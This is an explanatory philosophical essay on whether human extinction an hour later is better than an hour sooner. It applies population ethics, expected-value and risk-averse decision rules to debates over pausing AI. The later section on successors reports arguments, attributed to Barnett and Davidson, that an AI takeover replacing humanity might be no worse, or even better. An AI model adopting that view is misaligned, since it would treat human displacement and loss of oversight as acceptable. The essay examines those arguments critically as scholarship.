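# Is extinction an hour later better than extinction an hour sooner? Delay, existential risk and the case for pausing AI

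## The claim and the distinctions needed to judge it

The claim that human extinction is better an hour later than an hour sooner compares two possible histories. In both, the same people live the same lives until noon on a certain day. In one, every human then dies, painlessly and at once. In the other, they all die in the same way at one o'clock, after one more hour of ordinary life. No descendants or machines carry on afterwards in either history. Someone who calls the longer history better is claiming only that the extra hour has some value.

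The claim matters in practice in late 2026 because AI companies, governments and their critics are arguing over whether to slow the development of the most capable AI, by how much, and what would be lost by doing so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects a pause but wants the industry to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building, but also want limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every task. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Donald Trump dismissed the need for international guardrails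 in September, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Critics attack the companies from both sides. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" in Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), while Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds even Anthropic's best standards of caution "woefully inadequate". Waiting could also do harm. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) points to the benefits that people lose if nobody builds the technology, and Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient whose heart is already failing.

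### Three claims in one sentence

People can use the sentence about the hour to support any of three claims:

1. The comparison: of two histories alike until the end, the one in which extinction comes later is better.
2. The exchange claim: a given postponement of extinction is worth a given cost, or a given rise in risk.
3. The deciding claim: if an act postpones extinction, by however little, that is enough reason to choose it.

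The comparison only ranks extinction at one o'clock above extinction at noon. It doesn't measure how much better the later time is, and it holds everything else equal, which real decisions seldom do. The exchange claim needs such a measure, and there is a different exchange claim for every pairing of a postponement with a sacrifice. Some are easy to accept, such as giving up one cent to gain an hour for all humanity, and some are easy to refuse, such as enduring a century of famine for the same hour. The deciding claim amounts to accepting all of them, since an act that is right whenever it postpones extinction is right whatever the sacrifice.

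The implications therefore hold in only one direction. Anyone who accepts the deciding claim must accept every exchange claim, and anyone who would give something up for the extra hour must think later extinction is better. Someone who accepts only the comparison has not agreed to give up anything for the hour.

Suppose, for example, that a doctor tells a patient at nine in the morning to expect death at noon, and offers a pill that will delay it until one. The pill is free and has no side effects. The patient is comfortable, would like to go on talking to a daughter, and takes it. Now suppose that the pill might kill the patient immediately. If the chance of that is 10%, the pill gives an average of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 hours, compared with three hours without it, and a patient who cares only about time should take it. If the chance is 30%, the average falls to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 hours, and the same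 patient should refuse. The patient can refuse and still believe that dying at one is better than dying at noon. The same is true of a patient who refuses a perfectly safe pill because taking it would mean the daughter lost her house.

The parallel fails in one respect, because the daughter outlives the patient and keeps the house, but nobody outlives humanity. Whatever people save by forgoing the extra hour is useful only before the end. If extinction at noon were certain, saving anything would make little sense. In the choices people actually argue about, extinction is only possible, and much of the burden of delaying it falls on people in futures where it doesn't happen.

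### Extinction, risk and value

Existential risk, in wording that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) applies the term to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than to *Homo sapiens* as a biological species, because a species that changed itself beyond recognition might lose nothing of value. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even though people would go on living under it. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) adds climate change so extreme that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people, even if extinction comes no sooner. The date of extinction is therefore an incomplete measure of how well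 a history goes. It is the right measure for comparing extinction at noon with extinction at one o'clock only because the two histories are otherwise the same.

The philosopher Greaves also points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. On this view, extinction is a catastrophe in a sense relevant to decisions only if it comes early. Every possible history of humanity therefore has a last hour, and the histories differ in when that hour comes and what happens before it.

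Two measures of risk are easy to confuse. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival until then: 1% a year, say. The cumulative risk is the chance that catastrophe happens at some time within a whole period. If the hazard rates in successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₙ, the cumulative risk over n years is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

A steady risk of 1% a year comes to 9.6% over ten years and 63% over a hundred. Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% for existential risk over this century as fairly typical among people who had examined it by 2013. A 20% risk over a century, spread evenly, is a hazard rate of about 0.22% a year. The same cumulative risk can also be timed very differently. If the whole 20% risk falls in the last year of the century instead of the first, everyone has ninety-nine safe years before it.

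These percentages are not frequencies, because there are no past human extinctions to count. Bostrom takes probability to be roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. In this sense, a cave is unsafe for you if you can't tell whether a hungry lion is inside, even if the cave turns out to be empty.

Expected value is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An act with a one-in-five chance of giving humanity one more hour, and otherwise no effect, has an expected gain of twelve minutes. Greaves tentatively favours defining existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. Suppose everyone knew at noon that humanity could not last beyond one o'clock. Extinction at noon would then destroy all the remaining expected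 value, so it would be an existential catastrophe under this definition, although only an hour was at stake. Calling an event an existential catastrophe therefore doesn't establish how much anyone should give up to avoid it, and an exchange claim has to rest on the absolute size of the loss.

*Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives one way to measure the loss of an hour. It draws a curve of how good things are for humanity at each moment and takes the value of the future to be the area under it. An extra hour adds a strip one hour wide, with a height set by how good things are during that hour. What determines the height, and whose lives count towards it, depends on one's view of population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

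On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it, including people not yet born, so ten billion good lives are better than nine billion equally good ones. A person-affecting view judges outcomes by how they affect people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, so a couple who decide not to have a child haven't deprived any child of anything.

The two views differ greatly on how bad extinction would be. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates that, on a person-affecting view, sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the roughly six billion people then alive, assuming none of them would live long enough to enjoy the technology of the far future. That is a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. The total view also counts everyone who would have lived later. Bostrom (2013) estimates that this would be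 at least 10¹⁶ lives (ten million billion) even if humanity never leaves the Earth, based on a population of a billion people lasting for a billion years.

The two views differ little over a single hour because they count almost the same people: nearly everyone who would be alive between noon and one is already alive at noon. An hour for each of these roughly eight billion people adds up to about 900,000 years of life. The views differ more when the delay is long enough for new generations to be born.

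### Postponement, prevention and delay

In arguments about slowing AI, people often infer that if a technology arrives later, extinction will come later, and then that extinction is less likely. These are three different effects. Delay means that the technology arrives later. Postponement means that extinction comes later but is no less likely. Prevention means that extinction is less likely to happen at all within the period considered. Delay may lead to postponement, prevention, or neither.

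Suppose humanity faces a single danger over a hundred years. In year 50, a new technology arrives with a 20% chance of killing everyone immediately. If it doesn't, humanity survives to the end of the century. Expected survival within the century is then 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 100 = 90 years. The table shows variations on this case.

| What happens | Technology arrives | Chance of extinction within the century | Date of extinction, if it comes | Expected years of survival |
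|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | Year 50 | 20% | Year 50 | 90 |
| Postponement: shelters keep people alive for ten years after a disaster | Year 50 | 20% | Year 60 | 92 |
| Prevention: a better design halves the danger | Year 50 | 10% | Year 50 | 95 |
| Ten-year delay, and nobody uses the time | Year 60 | 20% | Year 60 | 92 |
| Ten-year delay, and people use the time to halve the danger | Year 60 | 10% | Year 60 | 96 |
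| Ten-year delay, but the danger is an asteroid due in year 50 | Year 60 | 20% | Year 50 | 90 |

Holding a technology back for ten years can gain two years of expected survival, six, or none. If nobody uses the time to reduce the danger, the delay only postpones extinction and gains two years, exactly as much as the shelters. If people use the time well, it gains six, mostly by preventing extinction and partly by postponing whatever danger remains. In the asteroid case it gains none, because the asteroid arrives at the same time regardless. Ord makes the corresponding point about speeding up progress in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), where he argues that whether it is good to bring all progress forward by a year depends crucially on whether the end of humanity comes forward with it. A delay can even do harm, for instance if the technology is the only thing that could have deflected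 the asteroid.

If the delay is an hour instead of ten years and nobody uses the time, the expected gain is the twelve minutes from before. Hardly anyone in the AI debate is asking for that. In a passage that The Indian Express quoted, Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if people spent the time making AI systems safe. That is an argument for prevention, and it would fail if the time were wasted, even for a reader who agrees that later extinction is better than sooner.

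Whether a measure prevents extinction or only postpones it depends on the period considered. If people delayed the technology by sixty years, it would arrive in year 110, and the chance of extinction within the century would fall from 20% to zero, but the chance within two centuries would still be 20%. Since humanity cannot last for ever, every prevention is a postponement over a long enough period, though the postponement may be as long as a billion years. The objection that a measure "only postpones" extinction therefore means little without the length of the postponement.

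## Why a later end seems better, and who denies it

An extra hour for each of the 8.3 billion people alive today adds up to about 950,000 years of life, or about 13,000 lives of 73 years each.

The comparison doesn't strictly need this sum, because everyone alive at noon gets an extra hour in the longer history and nobody is worse off. Even someone who distrusts adding up small benefits to different people can accept that a history is better if it is better for everyone in it. The total matters when a benefit to some people involves a loss to others. Da Silva argues, for instance, that sufficiently large gains to the present generation could make up for the well-being lost through extinction. This argues against some exchange claims, but someone who accepts it can still prefer extinction at one o'clock to extinction at noon.

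Ord's area under a curve puts the comparison in a general form. If v(t) is how well things are going for humanity at time t, and τ is the time when humanity ends, the value of the future in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* is

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt.

If only the end moves, from τ to τ + δ, the extra strip has an area of about v(τ) × δ, as long as v changes slowly. For a given delay, the gain therefore depends on how good life is at the end, not on how long history lasted before then or how good life was at its best.

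Ord names two main assumptions behind the framework. The first is that value is at least roughly a quantity that can be added up. The comparison doesn't need most of this, since it only requires the extra hour to be better than nothing. The second is that each bit of value belongs to a particular time. *Unfinished Business*, which develops an idea of the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. On this view, extinction soon would be unfortunate because important business would remain undone. If mathematicians finished a proof at half past twelve after people had worked on it for centuries, the last hour might be worth more than the pleasure anyone took in it, because it would also make the earlier effort worthwhile.

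Ord also doesn't discount later time. A discount would shrink the strip without turning a gain into a loss. At 1% a year, an hour a thousand years from now would count for about one twenty-thousandth as much as an hour today.

To get from the area under a curve to a verdict on real extinctions, one needs five premises:

1. The extra hour is good on balance.
2. More time is better for someone, or makes the world better even if it is better for nobody.
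3. Lives that begin during the hour don't spoil it.
4. It is right to rank uncertain prospects by their expected value.
5. Nothing of value follows humanity.

Each has its critics, and some philosophers deny the conclusion directly.

### Does the date matter at all?

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal standpoint it doesn't matter when humanity disappears. Some generation has to be the last, and its members will see their projects cut short with nobody to continue them. Delaying extinction passes that misfortune on to other people. A species also doesn't have a childhood and an old age as a person does, so humanity can't die tragically young. Lenman thinks it reasonable to want successors, but regards this as a personal concern, like wanting children. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, finds Lenman's argument about timing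 convincing.

This argument is much stronger for a delay of a thousand years than for a delay of an hour. Delaying extinction by a thousand years passes the misfortune to different people, but if the delay is only an hour, almost exactly the same people suffer it, and they have had an extra hour of life.

Handfield, in *A good exit*, accepts much of Lenman's case but notices an asymmetry. In every possible history, the last generation would benefit from a later end. Nobody has a matching complaint on the other side, because the people who would become the last generation instead would otherwise never exist. Handfield writes the well-being of generation i, in a history with n generations, as

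wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n),

where pᵢ stands for goods that the generation produces and enjoys itself, and sᵢ(n) for goods that it gets from later generations carrying on its projects. Handfield considers these shared goods the strongest reason to prolong the species. An extra hour adds to p but hardly at all to s. Someone who hopes that people will still sing their songs in two hundred years gains almost nothing from it.

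Handfield also doubts that lasting longer is good for a species in itself. Imagine a population the size of New York City's that lives for a fairly short period, and another the size of Swindon's that lasts far longer. Each life in one is matched by an equally good life in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history, and that seems right. But in the one o'clock history the lives themselves are longer, so the comparison doesn't depend on spreading the same lives over more time. Cholbi disagrees with Lenman for a different reason, arguing that people with an impersonal outlook have at least as much reason to hope that humanity continues.

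### Is the last hour worth having?

In an ordinary hour, many people sleep, work or talk, and some are in agony. Suppose that 5% of people have an hour so bad that they would rather skip it, while everyone else has an hour worth having. If one person's bad hour counts as much as another's good one, the hour is clearly good overall. It stops being good only if a bad hour counts at least nineteen times as much as a good one.

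Some people give suffering so much weight that they deny the later end is better. On a strict negative utilitarian view, only suffering counts, so an hour with one toothache is worse than no hour. Others hold that happiness can outweigh ordinary pain but never torture. They reach the same conclusion about almost any hour, since someone is probably being tortured somewhere in the world. Both groups would have to prefer extinction at noon to extinction at one, even if the extra hour brought great joy to billions and the only suffering was that of one tortured prisoner. By the same reasoning, they should prefer eleven o'clock to noon, and ten to eleven. Handfield notes that in the most extreme pessimistic theories, the best possible population is one in which nobody ever exists. Many people would reject the theories for that reason, but a convinced defender can accept the result.

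Farmed animals are a harder case, because counting them doesn't require any unusual weighting of suffering. Farmers keep tens of billions of land animals at any one time, mostly chickens. If there are four for every person, the extra hour is bad overall if the average farmed animal's hour is more than a quarter as bad as the average person's is good. Someone who thinks life in a crowded shed is wretched could easily believe that. If humanity died out at noon, most of the animals kept indoors would die of thirst or hunger within days, because nobody would feed them. An extra hour of humanity postpones those deaths and gives the animals another hour on the farm first. The objection gets stronger over longer postponements, because farmers go on breeding new animals. The hour could still be good for people, but whether it makes the world as a whole better depends partly on how bad farmed animals'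 lives are.

Fear is one reason to doubt that a later end is better. Suppose an asteroid could strike at noon without warning, or at one o'clock after astronomers announce it at noon. The later strike gives everyone another hour, but many would spend it in terror. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) takes a contractualist approach, which roughly asks what individuals could reasonably object to. It counts the suffering and death of existing people and the psychological trauma against extinction, but not the loss of people who would never be born. The terror would therefore count against the later strike. Some people would still be glad of an hour to phone their children, though others would rather never have known.

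The asteroid case doesn't refute the claim that a later end is better, because its two histories differ in how much warning people get as well as in when they die. If astronomers give an hour's warning in both, at eleven for a strike at noon or at noon for a strike at one, the dread is the same, and the later strike gives people one more ordinary hour beforehand.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whom Handfield discusses, suspects that the last generation's activities might be worth less even if nobody knows that the end is near, because ordinary activities may get much of their value from the existence of later people who care about similar things. This would lower the strip in Ord's diagram, though a hot bath or a talk with a friend would presumably keep most of its value.

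Some future hours will almost certainly be bad. In about five billion years the Sun will expand and engulf the Earth, millions of years after the planet has become too hot to live on. Far later, the universe will run short of usable energy. Handfield argues that if humanity lasts long enough, it will reach a time when every life still to come is wretched, and from then on an earlier end will be better from an impartial point of view. The people alive then might still have strong reasons of their own to carry on.

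One could resist this by holding that humanity's existence is good in itself, so that even a miserable hour is good in one respect. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that such views can't plausibly resolve the conflicts they create between this additional value and the welfare of future people. It is safer to claim only that a later end is better when the extra hours are worth living through. Most people's hours today seem to be, at least for the people themselves.

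### Better for whom?

Epicurus thought that death was nothing to us, because while we exist death isn't with us, and when it comes we don't exist. Srinivasan quotes this reasoning in *After the Meteor Strike*. If it is right, dying at noon is no worse for anybody than dying at one o'clock.

The usual answer is that death is bad because of what it takes away. Handfield uses a version of this, on which a particular death can harm you only if your life could have continued and ended in some better way. If you die at noon and would otherwise have had another good hour, your life contains one good hour fewer, which is a loss even though you aren't there to notice it. Ord's framework dates the missing value to the hour between noon and one, when you would have enjoyed it, which addresses the worry that the harm happens at no particular time.

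To reject the comparison, an Epicurean must also assume that one history can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. On the total view that assumption is false, because an hour of well-being makes the world better whether or not its absence would have harmed anyone. The Epicurean argument therefore counts against the comparison only for people who also hold a person-affecting view. That combination is hard to accept, because those who hold it can't say that a painless murder is bad for the victim, or that the dying patient who takes the free pill gains anything by living until one o'clock.

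### The babies born in the last hour

About 15,000 babies are born in an average hour. In the later history, they are born after noon and die by one, at an average age of half an hour. Those 15,000 extra deaths are not a good reason to call this history worse, because every birth eventually leads to a death, and anyone who wanted the fewest possible deaths would have to wish that nobody had ever been born.

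On the total view, the births hardly matter, because the babies live about 7,500 hours in total, less than a millionth of the 8.3 billion hours that everyone else gains. An hour of their lives would have to be, on average, more than a million times as bad as an ordinary hour is good to make the later history worse.

The average view, on which the best history is the one with the highest average lifetime well-being, requires more care. Suppose N people have lived by noon, with W good years between them. By one o'clock the total has risen by 950,000 years and the number of people by 15,000. The average goes up if

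950,000 / 15,000 > W / N,

which means that it goes up if the average life so far has contained fewer than about 63 good years. It has. Extinction at noon would cut off people who are in their early thirties on average, and for most of history average lifespans were at least as short. So the average view also favours one o'clock. The answer would be different in a community where everyone had already had ninety good years and births came at the same rate. There, an extra hour would lower the average, even if all the adults enjoyed it and every baby was content. Few people would think that a good reason to prefer noon.

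This version of the average view doesn't fit Ord's framework, because it makes the effect of a birth today depend on how well people lived thousands of years ago. Ord allows for another version, which adds up the average well-being at each moment. On that version, the births again make almost no difference.

Antinatalists, who think it wrong or harmful to bring people into existence, have the strongest objection to preferring the later end. They can agree that the adults benefit from another hour, since one can consistently think a life worth continuing but not worth starting. But they may also count each of the 15,000 additional births as a harm. For every baby born, other people gain a total of about 550,000 hours, or 63 years. An antinatalist willing to weigh harms to some against benefits to others could therefore still choose one o'clock, while one who thinks that benefits to existing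 people can never justify creating someone would choose noon.

Other philosophers say that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people. Owen Clifton discusses this objection in an abstract published by Queen's University. On this view, a contented baby born in the extra hour does not make the later extinction any better, but the adults' extra hour of life still counts in full.

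It is also unclear whether these lives are new. A baby born at half past twelve was a full-term fetus at noon, and extinction at noon would have killed it too. If a full-term fetus is already a person, the delay gives these babies more time, and the births in that hour add nobody new.

### A cautious rule that favours an earlier end

The noon and one o'clock histories are both fully specified, but nobody choosing how to deal with a real extinction risk knows what would follow survival. Most people who write about these choices rank the options by expected value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows how much the ranking depends on using expected value.

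Pettigrew's target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. The paper grants longtermists their view of what makes outcomes good and changes only the rule for choosing under uncertainty. The replacement comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and gives each one the weight

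R(chance of doing at least this well) − R(chance of doing better),

where R is a function that represents the chooser's attitude to risk. If R(x) = x, the weights are simply the probabilities. If R(x) = x^1.5, bad outcomes get more weight and good ones less. That is a moderate degree of caution. A birdwatcher with this attitude would take a guaranteed 36 new species over a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none.

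Pettigrew applies the rule to four possible futures. In the table, one unit of value is a year of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight under the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion years, happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100 million |
| Middling in length or quality | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
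| A billion years, miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 15 in 100 million |

The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but under the cautious rule it gets only about a fifth of the weight. If a donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other three futures in proportion, its expected value is about a billion years of extremely happy life. Under the cautious rule, however, this donation makes things worse, and one that made extinction slightly more likely would make them better, because changes to the weight of the miserable future matter more than changes to the weight of the happy one.

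Pettigrew doesn't urge anyone to make that donation, and stays neutral on what to conclude from the result. Many readers will take it as proof that the longtermist's view of value, or consequentialism itself, is wrong. An earlier version, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022), describes one possible way to avoid the result, which is to say that great art and science add value to the happy future without anything equally bad to match them in the miserable one. Pettigrew finds such adjustments a little ad hoc.

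Even people who aren't cautious may have to take the argument seriously. Pettigrew imagines that a lead climber roped to seven others must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that anyone who exposes others to possible harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Future generations will probably include many cautious people.

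Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case differently. They argue that the leader should avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent. They also point out that our choices affect which people will exist and how those people will feel about risk, so there may be no settled attitudes to consult. Their most practical objection is that someone who fears a miserable future has better options than extinction, such as working against permanent dictatorship or factory farming. Real attempts to hasten extinction would probably involve war, disease or environmental ruin, which could make a miserable future more likely.

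That reply concerns what people should do, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh grant in a note that sooner might still be better than later "if these were the options". They also give a case where the cautious rule favours earlier extinction although waiting could open up a useful choice. There is a 70% chance that humanity's planet and another planet will both become utopias, and a 30% chance that both will become dystopias. Humanity can end itself now, or first wait for a technology that would let it prevent civilisation on the other planet and has a 50% chance of being feasible. If a utopia scores 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0, and R(x) = x², ending now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. The rule therefore favours ending now, even though it ranks the gamble on either planet below an empty planet and waiting might prevent one of those gambles. This is a reason to hesitate before using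 the rule to decide whether a species should go extinct.

None of this affects the bare comparison, where the extra hour is certain to be ordinary and extinction is certain to follow, because an hour can't contain a billion years of misery. Caution matters again if we don't know what the hour will contain. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being worth +1 and a 10% chance of being worth −7. Its expected value is +0.2, but with R(x) = x^1.5 it scores about −0.17. A cautious person could reasonably decline that hour and still accept a safe one.

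### If something comes after

Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, suggests that the key difference with extinction is that nobody outlives the dead. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that an AI takeover differs in this respect from an asteroid that killed all complex life and left nothing behind, because AIs that displaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own, perhaps across many galaxies and perhaps full of beings with lives worth living.

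Barnett agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people who died. But every generation dies and gives way to others with somewhat different values, and Barnett doubts that replacement by AIs would have to be much worse. If well-being is what matters, whoever has it, the death of *Homo sapiens* isn't the end of value. Barnett thinks people who treat it as the end usually rely on an unstated preference for their own species.

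If Barnett is right, the area under the curve keeps growing after humans go extinct. Let an hour of humanity be worth h and an hour of the AI civilisation a. Suppose the AI civilisation will end on a fixed date, whenever it begins. Postponing human extinction by an hour then changes the total by h − a. If the AI civilisation is a thousand times as valuable per hour as ours, the postponement loses a thousand times what it gains, and on the total view earlier human extinction is better. The noon case avoids this result only because it rules out successors.

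One reply is that a might be zero. A machine could design power stations and settle planets without feeling anything, and if only experiences matter, a galaxy full of such machines would be worth no more than an empty one. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* concedes that work on aligning AI could be clearly valuable if it made future beings more likely to be conscious, but someone would have to show that it does. Uncertainty about consciousness doesn't refute Barnett's argument. If there is a 10% chance that the successors have good experiences, and their civilisation would then be worth a thousand times as much as ours, its expected value is still a hundred times ours, before subtracting anything for the chance that they are conscious but miserable.

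Another reply is that the successors might have good values. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would, partly because humans fall far short of those standards and current models are already nicer, more patient and more honest. But AIs that had killed or overpowered everyone wouldn't be a random sample, since doing so is evidence about their characters. The same applies to the human in Davidson's comparison, who seizes the world. Good successors are at least imaginable, as in the optimistic story in *Should The Future Be Human?*, where the AIs are a lot like people, only smarter.

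Many people would prefer a human future even if the AIs were happy and decent. Barnett tests this preference with a choice between two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another century in utopia, dies painlessly, and is replaced by sentient aliens. In the other, everyone alive has two hellish years, dies painfully, and is replaced by new humans. Barnett expects most people to choose the aliens, and is probably right. But the choice mostly shows how much people care about avoiding hell. Someone could choose the aliens here and still give up a lot to have human successors in a less lopsided case.

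Parents can care more about their own children without thinking them better than other people's. Partiality doesn't have to be based on biology, either. Handfield thinks that people's reasons to care about successors depend mainly on cultural continuity, which another species could in principle provide. AIs that understood human music and kept adding to it might count as heirs in this sense, while AIs that killed us and kept nothing of our culture would be more like strangers.

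People who are partial to those already alive can also still hold that a later end is better, despite Barnett's argument. They have to weight an hour of existing people's lives more heavily than an hour of the successors' by a factor greater than a/h. This takes only modest favouritism if the successors' hour is worth twice ours, but very few people are partial enough if it is worth a billion times ours. Everyone else would have to find another objection to Barnett's argument or accept that, impartially, it is better for the machines to have the hour.

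## How postponing extinction compares with making it less likely

Anyone who values an extra hour can ask how large a cut in the risk of extinction would be worth the same. Take one act that is certain to add an hour to humanity's history, and another that lowers the chance of imminent extinction by Δp. If humanity would last T more hours after escaping, and every hour is equally good, the second act gains Δp × T hours on average. The two acts are worth the same when

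Δp = 1 / T.

The size of the population cancels out, so the comparison depends only on how much time would be lost to extinction. A person-affecting view might count only the 40 years or so that the average living person has left. That is about 350,000 hours, so delaying extinction by one hour is worth as much as reducing its probability by about 3 in a million. The total view can count far more time.

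| Time at stake if humanity escapes | Change in probability worth one hour | Postponement worth one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years (people alive now) | 3 in a million | 5 months |
| A million years | 1 in 10 billion | 10,000 years |
| A billion years | 1 in 10 trillion | 10 million years |

The chance in the last row is about the same as getting 43 heads in a row with a fair coin. Someone who accepts that row should give up a guaranteed extra hour for all humanity in exchange for any reduction in extinction risk larger than the one in that row. If there is only a 20% chance that the postponement will be needed, the changes in the middle column are a fifth as large.

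### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* contains a famous calculation of this kind, but it concerns a delay in starting to settle space, not a delay in extinction. Stars burn and usable energy runs down whether or not anyone is there to use it, so at every moment before settlement begins, people could have been living around those stars and aren't.

Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. If each person lived a hundred years, more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives would be lost with each second of delay. For his higher estimate, Bostrom assumes that people could live as computer simulations. A computer powered by a star's whole output might perform 10⁴² operations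 a second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds, and the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Even at the lower rate, an hour's delay would lose more lives than Bostrom later estimated could be lived on Earth in a billion years.

None of this measures what humanity would gain if extinction came an hour later. If people die out before they settle space, delaying extinction by an hour gives about eight billion people one more hour of life. Delaying settlement by an hour takes an hour of life from at least 10²³ people, assuming that settlement must end at the same time whenever it starts. The loss from delaying settlement is therefore at least ten trillion times as large as the gain from delaying extinction.

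These numbers look like an argument for hurrying. Bostrom concludes the opposite, because humanity might never settle space at all. Let p be the chance that it does, and T the length of the settled future if it starts now. A delay of D years reduces the expected length from p × T to p × (T − D). One extra percentage point of probability makes up for the delay if

(p + 0.01)(T − D) = p × T.

If T is a billion years and p is close to one, D is about 10 million years. If p is 50%, D is nearly 20 million. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". The number of lives lost per second cancels out of the equation, so a reader who doubts that simulated people are possible can still accept the conclusion. People today could probably speed up or delay settlement by only years or decades. A ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of a billion-year future, so it is worthwhile if it makes that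 future more likely by more than 1 in 100 million. Bostrom therefore concludes that utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed.

The argument relies on the total view, on expected value, and on counting distant years almost as much as near ones. Bostrom says that it still holds if the future is discounted a little, but not if it is discounted much. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the whole future counts for only about as much as the next hundred years would without a discount, and reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify about one year of delay.

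The comparison also changes on a person-affecting view that counts only people alive today. Because technological forecasts fail so often, Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to give less than about a 1% chance that some of them will live to enjoy a settled universe. They could lose an enormous benefit by dying of old age first, so someone who holds this view has to weigh speed against safety. Bostrom works out this trade-off in detail in his 2026 model of the timing of superintelligence.

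### When prevention turns out to be postponement

The table above assumes that humanity lasts for a fixed time once it has escaped. In reality, humanity would face other dangers afterwards, which can change the result completely.

Imagine that the hazard rate is h per hour and never changes. Let E be the average number of further hours that humanity completes. It has a 1 − h chance of getting through the next hour, and if it does, it has completed one hour and has the same prospects as before. So

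E = (1 − h)(1 + E), which gives E = (1 − h) / h.

If we removed all risk from the next hour, humanity would be certain to survive it and would then expect E more hours, for a total of 1 + E. The gain is exactly one hour, whatever h is. Every possible extinction date would also move back by an hour, so the chance of surviving 101 hours would equal the previous chance of surviving 100. Removing all risk for an hour is therefore equivalent to postponing extinction by an hour.

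An hour with no risk of extinction might save the whole future, but the chance that it does is small. At a steady risk of 1% a year, the chance of extinction in a given hour is about 1 in 870,000, and the average future is about 870,000 hours long, so a safe hour adds about one hour to the expected future. If the risk were ten times as high, a safe hour would be ten times as likely to save humanity, but the future it saved would on average be only a tenth as long.

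David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* works with centuries instead of hours. The philosopher takes the basic model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, as an earlier version of the paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), makes clear. Each century that humanity survives has value v, each carries the same risk r, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is

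v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) / r.

Cutting this century's extinction risk, r, by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for what comes later, a total of v/r. The expected gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 90%, and the value of the future from 0.8 × 5 = 4 centuries to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, a gain of half a century. Halving a risk of 2% also gains half a century, because the value rises from 0.98 × 50 = 49 centuries to 0.99 × 50 = 49.5. Even removing the century's risk entirely gains only one century. Cutting the risk by one percentage point, from 20% to 19%, gains five years, compared with 10 million years in the last row of the table.

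In this model, a higher risk of extinction does not change the value of halving that risk, and it lowers the value of removing a given number of percentage points. A cut of 0.1 percentage points gains half a year if the risk is 20% a century, and fifty years if it is 0.2%. People who are very worried about extinction usually think instead that their worry makes prevention more valuable.

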